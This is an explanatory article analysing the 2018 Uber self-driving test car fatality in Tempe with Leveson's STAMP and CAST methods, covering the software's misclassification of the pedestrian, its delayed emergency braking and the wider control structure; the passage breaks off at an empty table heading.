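# System-theoretic analyses of the 2018 Uber automated test vehicle fatality in Tempe

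## The crash and the control model of accidents

Elaine Herzberg died on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing the car with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later named that employee's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Researchers who study accidents with systems theory ask more broadly which people, programs and organisations were meant to keep a self-driving test car from hitting a pedestrian, and why together they failed to do so that night.

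### What happened on North Mill Avenue

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), which was still under development. The ADS could drive only on routes that ATG had mapped. On those routes it did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. The operator, an employee in the driver's seat, was there to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

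The vehicle operator was 44, had worked for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group since June 2017, and had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The route was an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe, and she was on her second lap that evening. The car had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, and the automated driving system had driven continuously for the last 19.

At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on North Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane, at about the speed limit of 45 mph. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg, who was 49, was walking across the car's path from the central median towards the far side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north. The ADS first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It did not slow the car for her, but it had begun to slow for a right turn ahead, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards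 her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Herzberg died at the scene, and the operator was unhurt.

NTSB investigators found no defect in the car's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, tires or wheels that could have affected how it performed, and the ADS had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

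### Safety as a control problem

The traditional model of accidents does not easily explain an accident in which nothing broke. Engineers have long treated an accident as a chain of events, each directly caused by the one before, with a failed part or a human mistake somewhere in the chain. They therefore try to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between events. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an everyday case that fits this model badly. A rental company near the coast of Washington state had equipped its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. One day, car ferries serving the islands off the coast carried some of these cars, and none of them could drive off on arrival. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks came.

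The events form a chain: the ferry moves, the device registers motion and disables the car, and the car blocks the deck. No link in this chain is a failure, since the device and the ferry both worked exactly as their designers intended. A more reliable device would have disabled the cars more consistently. The problem arose from the interaction between the two systems. The device's designers had treated motion with the engine off as a sign of theft, which it is not on a ferry, and apparently nobody at either company was responsible for checking one system against the other.

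Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a model for accidents of this kind in the journal *Safety Science* in 2004. The model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and its main text is her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP is based on the idea that safety emerges from the way the parts of a whole system interact, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each schedule might be sensible on its own, but together they would cause chaos over Chicago at five in the afternoon. Somebody has to control the traffic as a whole. STAMP treats safety in general as a problem of control, and broken parts and chains of events as one kind of explanation among several.

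A controller enforces safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must hold to avoid a loss. For example, two aircraft must keep a minimum separation, and power must never be on while an access door is open. In STAMP, an accident happens when the parts of a system interact in a way that violates such a constraint. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well the controls enforce these constraints. Older methods multiply the probability of a failure by its severity, so a car with no broken parts looks safe. Assessing its risk by Leveson's definition requires knowing who or what was keeping it away from people, and how well.

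The basic unit of the model is the control loop, as found in thermostats and autopilots. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process through actuators such as brakes or valves. Sensors send back feedback about the state of the process. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, the set of assumptions it holds about the process, and then uses that model to choose the next action. A program's process model may be only a few stored variables, while a person's is a mental model.

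Many accidents come from a controller's process model that does not match the facts. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Thrust reversers slow a plane after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the designers had written software to block them in flight. The pilots and the software both controlled the reversers, and the software could override the pilots. It relied on signals such as the weight on the wheels and their rotation speed, which did not indicate a landing because the wheels hydroplaned. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software's process model still had the aircraft as "airborne". The software blocked the command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

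A process model can be wrong from the start, through poor training or a software flaw, or it can become wrong because feedback is false, missing or late. A controller can also have a correct picture and decide badly. Either way the outcome is an unsafe control action. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, sorts these into four types, which are easiest to see in a driver's use of the pedals:

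- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. A driver does not brake for a child in the road.
- The controller gives an unsafe command. A driver presses the accelerator with the child still in front of the car.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early or too late. A driver brakes for the child, but only when the car can no longer stop in time.
- The control action stops too soon or goes on too long. A driver brakes in time and then lifts the pedal before the car has stopped.

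Whether pressing a brake pedal is safe therefore depends on the state of the road at that moment. The four types leave out one other case, in which a controller gives the right command but nothing carries it out, as happened to the Warsaw pilots.

Controllers are also controlled by those above them. A company controls its operators through procedures, training and staffing, and learns about them from reports and recordings. A government controls the company through laws, permits and inspections. Leveson draws these loops one above another, from the machine up to the legislature, and the full diagram is the safety control structure. A control can be anything that limits behaviour, such as a mechanical interlock, a maintenance routine, an insurance premium, a court or a workplace culture.

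Leveson's worked example shows why the upper levels matter. In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The safety devices worked as designed until the reactor burst, but one of them closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas as its pressure rose. The operators turned up the heat when it was already too high, because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and had no instrument showing how fast the temperature was climbing. Both the design and the operators' actions rested on the belief that the fluid used for warming could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. The inspectors overseeing the company mostly checked that it had the right procedures on paper. An investigator who looked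 only at the operators' actions would have missed the mistaken belief about the fluid, and the next crew would have relied on it too.

### How an investigator uses CAST

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's procedure for using it in an investigation. Leveson and Thomas distinguish CAST, which investigators use to explain a loss that has occurred, from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers use during development to find how losses could occur.

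Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five steps. The software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises them in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, and in outline they are these:

1. Gather the facts. The investigator sets the boundary of the system, describes the loss, names the hazard behind it and the constraints that would have prevented it, lists the events without judging anyone, and examines the physical equipment.
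2. Model the safety control structure that existed for this hazard.
3. Examine each controller in the structure. What did it contribute to the loss, what did it take to be true, and in what circumstances did it act?
4. Look for flaws that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication between controllers, a weak safety culture, economic pressure, or changes over time that nobody tracked.
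5. Recommend changes to the structure, assign someone to carry out each one, and set up feedback to find out whether it worked.

At most of these steps, the investigator also writes down questions they can't yet answer from the evidence. This list is the method's main protection against a premature verdict.

For the third step, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course notes from 2016, tells investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. This guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened. The statement that a pilot should have checked the compass may be correct, but it does not explain why the pilot did not. The notes instead direct investigators to consider the person's goals and whether they conflicted, unwritten norms,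 demands on the person's attention, and the difference between information that was available somewhere and information the person could observe.

The notes apply this to Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft had no faults, but the runway was too short for it. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the analysis. The crew's unsafe control actions were taxiing to runway 26 instead of runway 22 and not checking their heading against the runway's. But they believed they were on runway 22. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their chart did not show the change. The runway's lights were off, and the crew had the impression that lights were out all over the airport. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the construction, but Comair left it out of the crew's flight papers because it trusted the airport's recorded broadcast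 to pass such notices on. The air traffic controller had not included all the notices in the broadcast. Each party had a wrong process model of what another party was doing.

CAST explains actions without excusing them, and it leaves blame to the courts. A more serious difficulty is that a method which examines every level of a structure will find something at every level. The course notes largely support this point, since they list operator "error", flawed management decisions, flaws in equipment, problems of safety culture and regulatory deficiencies as almost always present. Finding them after a crash therefore shows rather little. To do more than list faults, an analyst has to show how each one weakened the enforcement of a constraint that the accident violated, and some of the faults in any organisation will fail that test.

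### The evidence

CAST begins with facts, and the facts about Tempe come almost entirely from the NTSB. The agency issued a preliminary report in May 2018 and adopted its final report on 19 November 2019. Between the two, it released a public docket of detailed factual reports on subjects such as the vehicle's automation, ATG's operations and the recorded video. By regulation, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties, and the agency does not assign fault or liability. In that respect its work resembles CAST, although it must still name a probable cause.

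The record of the last seconds is unusually good. ATG gave investigators data covering the preparation for the trip and the whole drive on public roads, together with a playback of what the sensors registered. The car also carried cameras facing forwards, backwards and inwards at the operator. Because ATG was itself under investigation, an independent check on its data is useful, and Volvo's control modules provide one for the car's motion. They recorded speed and similar quantities just before and after the impact, and the NTSB found the two sources consistent. There is no independent record of how the ADS classified Herzberg. Volvo's driver-assistance systems were switched off during the trip and stored no data about their operation.

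The NTSB's human and organisational record of Tempe can establish that a company made a choice, but it may not explain why, which also limits any CAST analysis based on it. Leveson faced the same limit when working from the official report on Moerdijk. She could only surmise some of the reasons behind management's decisions, because the investigators had not taken a control view and so had not asked for them.

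Few system-theoretic studies of the crash have been published. Human factors researcher Neville Stanton and colleagues published a STAMP-CAST analysis in 2019, before the NTSB's final report was available.

### The hazard, the constraints and the control structure in Tempe

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. They say a hazard statement must describe the whole system and not name a faulty part. Their list of beginners' mistakes includes "operator is distracted", which they class as a possible cause of a hazard, to be examined later. The NTSB did not frame its findings in these terms, so the hazard and constraints for Tempe are inferred from the NTSB's facts and worded according to Leveson and Thomas's rules.

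The loss is the death of a road user. The hazard is that an automated test vehicle does not keep a safe distance from a person on the road. To obtain the main constraint one turns the hazard round, and a further constraint covers the case in which the hazard has already begun to develop:

- A test vehicle must keep a safe distance from every person on the road, including people who cross where they are not supposed to.
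- If the vehicle is losing that distance, some controller must detect it and act in time to prevent a collision or reduce its force.
- Nobody may let a test vehicle drive itself on a public road unless a controller able to enforce both of these limits is at work throughout the drive.

The last of these is more than a simple inversion. It is included because the first two apply to whoever is controlling the car at a given moment, while people who were nowhere near the car were responsible for deciding to put it on the road.

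The NTSB lists Herzberg's crossing among the contributing factors, since she crossed outside a crosswalk and her blood tested positive for drugs that can impair judgement. In the control model, whether her behaviour counts as a given or as something to influence depends on which controller is being examined. For ATG, pedestrians who cross in the wrong place are part of the surroundings, which the company could not prevent and had to expect. The city of Tempe has some control over where people cross, because it decides on the signs and the design of the median.

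The table arranges the NTSB's facts as a control structure. The facts are the agency's, and the arrangement is again an inference.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Speed and path of the car | Steering, throttle, braking | Lidar (laser ranging), radar, cameras |
| Operator | The ADS and, after taking over, the car | Engaging and disengaging the ADS; braking and steering | View of the road, a tablet display, audible alerts |
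| ATG engineers and managers | Design of the ADS; the operators; the test programme | Software, choice of routes and test conditions, procedures, training, number of operators per car | Driving data, events that operators flag on the tablet, video of operators |
| Volvo | Design of the base vehicle and its own collision-avoidance systems | Factory-installed warning and automatic braking; the means for ATG to have them switch off | Dealings with ATG over how the two systems would interact |
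| City of Tempe | Road layout and, through it, where people walk | Signs, crosswalks, design of the median | Crash history, which listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries at the site in ten years |
| State of Arizona | Testing on the state's roads | Rules for test vehicles, with no safety-focused approval process at the time | No safety application to review |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (federal regulator) | Vehicles and developers nationwide | Vehicle safety standards, guidance on automated vehicles | Safety self-assessments that developers could choose to submit |

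Three of these controllers could apply the car's brakes: the ADS, the operator, and Volvo's City Safety system, which could brake without either of the others. City Safety was inactive whenever the ADS was driving. In the 5.6 seconds after the first detection, the second constraint therefore depended on the ADS and the operator, and each affected what the other needed to do.

The loops also run at very different speeds. The ADS updated its picture of the road many times in the last five seconds, while an operator needs a second or so to look up and react. ATG could change its software or staffing over weeks, and a state takes months to write a rule. ATG's engineers and managers, Volvo, the city, the state and the federal regulator could not have acted in those seconds, so anything they contributed, good or bad, came before the car left the garage. They mostly had to control other controllers.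 ATG needed an accurate picture of how its operators behaved when alone in a car at night, and Arizona needed one of how ATG managed its tests. A gap in the feedback column is therefore as much a finding as a bad decision, and the state's cell in that column has the least in it.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes advise an investigator to start with the physical process and work upward, adding each controller to explain a weakness already found below it. In Tempe the physical process explains little about the crash, because the car was sound and its brakes worked. The direct controller is the ADS, which detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but did not slow down for her.

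## How the software kept losing track of the pedestrian's path

The car's sensors gave the ADS Herzberg's position for 5.6 seconds, but for the first four the ADS did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. In STAMP's terms, the ADS was a controller with a wrong process model. It received good enough signals, unlike the Airbus software at Warsaw, but its rules for updating the model discarded much of their information about her movement.

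### From sensor readings to a predicted path

The ADS's process model consisted of a detailed map of the route, the objects the sensors had found on or near the road, and their predicted paths. NTSB investigators describe three kinds of sensor that supplied its data. A lidar on the roof measured distances in every direction, to a range of over 100 metres. Eight radars around the car had a narrow long-range scan that reached 180 metres. The ADS used images from eleven cameras to find and classify obstacles and to read signs and traffic lights.

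The ADS combined the three sources into one picture (sensor fusion), prioritizing some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones. Radar detected Herzberg first, at about 350 feet, and lidar followed 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 325 feet (about 100 metres). She becomes visible in the recording from the ADS's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's timeline lists lidar as the source of every classification after the first, so the cameras probably contributed little until late.

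The ADS tracked each object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" (unknown). It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class, meaning what an object of that kind would normally be doing in that place. The ADS then generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, which is the record of where the sensors had already found it. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed its plan.

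Goals are useful because a few tenths of a second of movement are a poor guide to where a car will be in four seconds, while cars in a lane nearly always continue along it. But a prediction made this way depends heavily on the class being right. ATG's rules for the classes were these:

- A vehicle in a travel lane generally had the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic.
- A bicycle in a travel lane could receive the same goal.
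- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The ADS could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, if it went on classing the person as a pedestrian.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The ADS took it to be standing still and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

Changes of class were dangerous because the ADS stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. This left the ADS with a single position for the object, which is not enough to calculate a speed or a direction. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, also interpret the NTSB's findings to mean that the ADS lost the information about the pedestrian's path each time her class changed.

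### Where she was and what the ADS predicted

Herzberg's real path was simple, and the NTSB's road measurements allow a rough reconstruction. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Two 13.6-foot through lanes and a 4-foot bicycle lane took up 31.2 feet, leaving about 20 feet beside the median, where two left-turn lanes were starting to form. The car's lane, the right-hand through lane, therefore ran from about 33 to 47 feet from the median curb.

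When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from that curb. If the car hit her near the middle of its lane, about 40 feet from the curb, she had covered about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk of 5.4 feet per second. This estimate is consistent with the NTSB's, which places her just inside the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact. At a steady pace, she would then have been 19 feet from the curb, within a foot of that lane's edge.

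The table compares these estimated positions with the classes and paths in the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Path the ADS predicted | Her distance from the median curb (estimate) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | 10 ft | Radar estimates a speed; the ADS finds no conflict |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | 12 ft | The ADS treats her as a new object with no history or speed |
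| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 18 ft | The class changes and the ADS drops the history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | 19 ft | The class holds, so the ADS applies a vehicle's goal and a short history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left through lane | 20 to 26 ft | The ADS drops the history at every switch |
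| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 26 ft | The class changes and the ADS drops the history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | 27 ft | The class holds, so the ADS applies a bicycle's goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 32 ft | The ADS drops the history and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 34 ft | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the ADS registers an emergency |

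At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to pass to the right of the pedestrian. She was walking from left to right, so the manoeuvre would have taken the car across her path. The plan was sensible for a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later it was no longer workable.

### What her positions would have predicted

Suppose that the ADS had kept every position and simply extended the line. By 3.9 seconds before impact it would have had 1.7 seconds of observations, during which she had moved from 10 feet to about 19.8 feet from the curb, or 5.8 feet per second. The car was 3.9 seconds away. At the same pace, her position when it arrived would be

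19.8 + (5.8 × 3.9) ≈ 42 feet,

which is inside the car's lane. This is an estimate from the NTSB's rounded distances, and a real tracking program has to work with noisier data. But the margin is fairly wide. An error of two feet either way in the distance she had covered would still put her in the lane when the car got there.

The car also had room to stop. It was then about 243 feet from the point of impact. Even with the limits ATG had set on how hard the ADS could brake, a car at that speed could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, assuming the brakes responded immediately.

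The ADS never had 1.7 seconds of usable history for the pedestrian. It had one usable position at 4.2 seconds before impact and 0.3 seconds of movement at 3.9 seconds, during which she had walked less than two feet. For the next second or so, the ADS kept changing her classification, so the history had no time to build up. At 2.5 seconds, the ADS could use only the last tenth of a second of data, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

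Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said at the board's meeting that the system "waffled" over how to classify the pedestrian (FOX 10 Phoenix, *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*). The switching need not have been dangerous in itself, because a program can alternate between "vehicle" and "bicycle" and still calculate that the object is moving to the right at walking pace if it keeps the object's past positions.

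Lost history probably does not explain everything, however. The timeline lists Herzberg only as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for the last full second of that period it lists one predicted path, straight along the left through lane. She moved about five feet sideways in that second, more than a third of the lane's width. The class had not changed, so the ADS should still have had the history for that period, but the timeline lists no new prediction. The most likely explanation is that the goal the ADS assumed for a bicycle outweighed the movement that the lidar had measured. This is an inference, and the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many factors that its timeline leaves out. If the inference is right, a longer history might not have been enough without a change to the assumed goals.

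The class "other" had a similar weakness because the ADS assumed that unknown objects stand still. The ADS classified the pedestrian as "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. No reclassification erased her recorded positions during that second, but the ADS still predicted that she would not move.

### Could the software see jaywalkers?

A simpler explanation became popular when the NTSB opened its docket in November 2019. In the Bloomberg story *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, Beene and Levin (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that the car could not recognise all pedestrians. *Blind Spot*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and described the car's software as "programmed to ignore jaywalkers".

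The automated driving system (ADS) detected Herzberg and tracked her until the impact, but it never assigned her to its pedestrian class. According to the NTSB's description of the system's rules, the ADS could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The stronger retellings have a basis in the NTSB's own wording. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports in the docket, says the ADS failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It adds that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats this almost word for word. NBC Boston quotes a blunter version from another docket document, which says the ADS could not classify any object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk.

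The narrower account, in which the ADS could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian but would not assign them the goal of crossing, fits more of the evidence. Both NTSB reports describe a rule for predicting the path of pedestrians who are away from a crosswalk, and the ADS could never have applied that rule if it recognized pedestrians only at crosswalks. The analysis in the NTSB's final report also says that the ADS could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it describes identifying objects as a hard task for any such system. The NTSB never explains in detail why the ADS did not once use the class "pedestrian" in 5.6 seconds. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person on foot pushing one does not clearly belong to any of the four classes.

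Adding the jaywalking goal that the ADS lacked for pedestrians would not, on its own, have helped Herzberg, because the ADS would still have applied the goals of vehicles and bicycles to her.

*Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* quotes an earlier account, leaked from inside Uber and published by the newsletter The Information. According to the leak, executives believed that the software was set too strongly to disregard "false positives" such as a floating plastic bag. The NTSB's timeline does not support this explanation for the first four seconds. It shows the ADS predicting paths for the pedestrian throughout, most of them wrong, and shows no point at which the ADS dismissed her as harmless debris. Concern about false alarms did influence what came next, because it was ATG's reason for action suppression, the one-second delay in braking that began 1.2 seconds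 before impact.

### The assumptions behind the design

The ADS had reported no failure, and its rules for goals and history operated as ATG had designed them. The misclassifications come closest to a failure in the ordinary sense, but classification software routinely makes mistakes, and the NTSB treats these as a limitation that ATG should have anticipated and managed. As with the rental cars on the ferry, the danger came from an interaction between components that might each have been tolerable if paired differently. The classifier often changed its output, and the path predictor started again whenever it did.

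Analysts using CAST try to explain why such a design made sense to the people who chose it. The NTSB did not record ATG's reasons for dropping the history. One possible reason is that a change of class can mean the sensors have picked up a different object, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked car. Joining the two sets of positions would then produce a path that neither object had followed. The rules imply three assumptions, all of which were false on North Mill Avenue: that an object's class would soon stop changing, that an unknown object could safely be treated as stationary, and that anything classed as a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane.

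People at ATG had good evidence that pedestrians did not keep to crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and the company's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. ATG's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers by using motorised dummies as pedestrians on a closed track, but its software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. The NTSB's account does not establish whether the operators' experience ever reached the engineers who wrote the prediction rules, so a CAST investigator would list this as an open question.

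The missing requirement follows from the safety constraint that a test vehicle must keep a safe distance from every person on the road. To enforce that constraint, the ADS had to check whether any object's observed movement would bring it into the car's path, whatever its class and however often the class changed. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at Bielefeld University, made a similar point on a mailing list for safety engineers shortly before the NTSB adopted its report. Working from a press account, Ladkin observed that the resets prevented the software from applying any rule of the form "whatever this is, we are going to hit it". Ladkin thought a decent hazard identification process would have caught both the resets and the poor provision for pedestrians away from crossings.

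Replying to Ladkin in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019), an engineer at Honeywell, questioned the whole emphasis on classification. Driscoll suggested that only two classes were necessary: objects that a car must not hit, and objects light enough to hit safely, such as blown snow or plastic bags. Two classes are too few for predicting movement, because many people walk towards a road and stop at its edge, and a car that only extended their movement in a straight line would keep braking for them. But ATG could have run a simple check on movement alongside its predictions based on class, and Herzberg was already in the roadway when the radar detected her.

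A CAST analysis then moves up the control structure, since a program cannot check the assumptions built into it. Ryan and colleagues take a similar step in analyzing responsibility. They describe the ADS as a cause of the crash but not a moral agent, and they connect its poor performance with weaknesses in ATG's risk assessment. They argue that the resulting late warning left the operator carrying more of the risk.

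### What ATG changed

ATG had rewritten both parts of the prediction process by December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads. The ADS now kept an object's earlier positions when the class changed, and it generated paths from the class and all of those positions. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's factual report, ATG had been planning some changes to its technology and operations before the crash, but the report does not say whether they included these.

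ATG simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018. In the simulation, the ADS classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that point, early enough to prevent the crash.

The result comes from ATG itself, which tested the software on a scene its engineers had already had six months to study. It does not isolate the effect of keeping the history, because the software included other changes. In the simulation, the ADS also classified the pedestrian correctly with 4.5 seconds to go. The old version had failed with an object whose class kept changing, and the NTSB's description of the simulation does not indicate that the new version faced this problem.

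## Why the vehicle did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 73 feet from Herzberg, the ADS's process model finally showed, correctly, that she would be in the car's lane. The car slowed by only about 4 mph before it hit her, and most of that drop came from slowing it had already begun for its turn. ATG's rules for emergencies prevented it from braking harder.

### Two systems behind one phrase

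Two separate decisions limited the car's emergency braking. ATG restricted how its own ADS could brake in an emergency, and ATG and Volvo arranged for City Safety, Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking system, to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. News stories often explained the lack of braking by reporting that Uber had disabled the car's emergency brakes, treating the two decisions as one.

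The confusion dates from May 2018. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* covered the Volvo and Uber systems separately. It noted that Volvo's functions were off under computer control, but gave no reason. It then reported Uber's explanation that the self-driving system was prevented from making emergency braking manoeuvres "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) applied that explanation to the Volvo's automatic braking, so readers could easily conclude that Uber had turned off a proven safety system to get a smoother ride. The reasons that Uber and Volvo later gave for turning off City Safety were quite different.

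### The rules for an emergency

In ordinary driving, the ADS changed speed and direction gradually. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. At that jerk, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s². Stopping within these limits required roughly 140 feet, which the car would cover in about two seconds at the speed it was travelling. If the ADS recognised a stationary obstacle in its lane less than about two seconds before reaching it, the situation was therefore an emergency by definition.

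When the ADS detected an emergency, it began a one-second "action suppression", withholding its planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the ADS did not sound an alert at the start of it. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the operator when it suppressed braking, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this.

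If the hazard remained after the second had passed and the operator had not acted, the ADS checked whether braking within its two limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. ATG had not designed the ADS to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The ADS declared an emergency only when braking within the limits was already too little to prevent a collision, and then it waited another second, during which a car at 43 mph travels about 63 feet. The test that followed was almost certain to fail unless the person had moved clear or the prediction had changed. The ADS would therefore brake hard after an emergency mainly when the danger had already started to pass. This inference follows from the rules the NTSB describes, although the agency does not draw it.

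In Tempe, the ADS waited from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The test then failed, so the ADS sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.18 seconds later, which disengaged the ADS. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the slowdown had started by then.

The table sorts these steps by Leveson and Thomas's types of unsafe control action. The classification is an inference from the NTSB's facts.

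| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Withheld braking | Command not given when safety required it |
| 1.2 | Gave the operator no alert | Missing feedback to the operator |
| 0.2 | Sounded the alert | Given too late |
| 0.2 | Planned a gradual slowdown | Unsafe command, because the braking was too weak; also too late |

Leveson and Thomas count weak braking as an unsafe control action in its own right, giving the example of an aircraft whose automatic brakes apply too little force during landing. The alert fits the scheme less well, because the operator supervised the ADS, and a signal from the ADS to her is strictly feedback, not a control action. Leveson and Thomas think such mislabelling seldom matters, because the analyst later examines missing and late feedback and finds the same problem there.

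ATG treated the operator as the main countermeasure in an emergency. Leveson and Thomas reject the argument that such a safeguard makes a failure to brake safe. In their aircraft example, the pilots can always brake by hand, but an analyst still lists the automatic brakes' failure to come on as unsafe because the safeguard may not always work. ATG's rules also made the operator's task hard. She was to step in only if a collision was truly imminent, not if the software had merely misjudged an object, and she had to tell the difference without knowing whether the ADS had detected anything.

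### Why ATG chose to wait

ATG worried about false alarms, in which the developmental ADS would detect a nonexistent hazard and make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid it.

The worry about false alarms had some basis. CityLab (2018) cited an internal Uber performance report, obtained by BuzzFeed, on testing in Arizona. In one week of March 2017, the cars averaged two miles between "bad experiences", the company's term for incidents such as hard braking or a forceful jerk that might startle a passenger. The figure is from a year before the crash and does not show how many of those incidents were false alarms. But the ADS reclassified Herzberg several times in about a second, and software that does this would plausibly also predict collisions that disappeared a moment later.

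Unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* that a car that often brakes hard puts itself at risk because other drivers follow too closely. ATG's records are consistent with this. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed hard braking.

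A one-second wait was a reasonable filter for an engineer who expected frequent false alarms and an attentive operator. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls the delay a feature of the design, not a bug. But the ADS could not initially distinguish a false emergency from a real one, so it delayed braking in both cases, and braking does the most good in the first second of a real emergency. Templeton suggests a more selective rule that requires more certainty before hard braking if another vehicle is close behind. ATG's cars had rear-facing radars that could have detected such a vehicle.

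*Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a Business Insider story by Matousek and Bort, reported that, according to some employees, Uber turned off emergency braking features partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018. The story also described emails showing that the developers had altered the car's ability to swerve. The NTSB's final report gives only the false-alarm explanation. Both motives could have played a part, since braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags would concern engineers and also spoil a demonstration.

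### What the brakes could have done

The ADS recorded speeds of 43.2 mph at 1.2 seconds before impact, 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds and 39.0 mph just before the car hit Herzberg. Averaging between these readings puts the car about 22.3 metres (73 feet) from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. For steady braking, the impact speed *v* depends on the starting speed *u*, the deceleration *a* and the distance *d*:

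v² = u² − 2ad

With a starting speed of 19.3 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s², this gives

v² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60,

so the car would have hit her at about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. The table gives estimates for other cases. They assume that the brakes respond instantly, that the car does not swerve and that Herzberg is at the same point when the car arrives. Where a jerk limit applies, the deceleration builds up from zero.

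| Braking | Impact speed |
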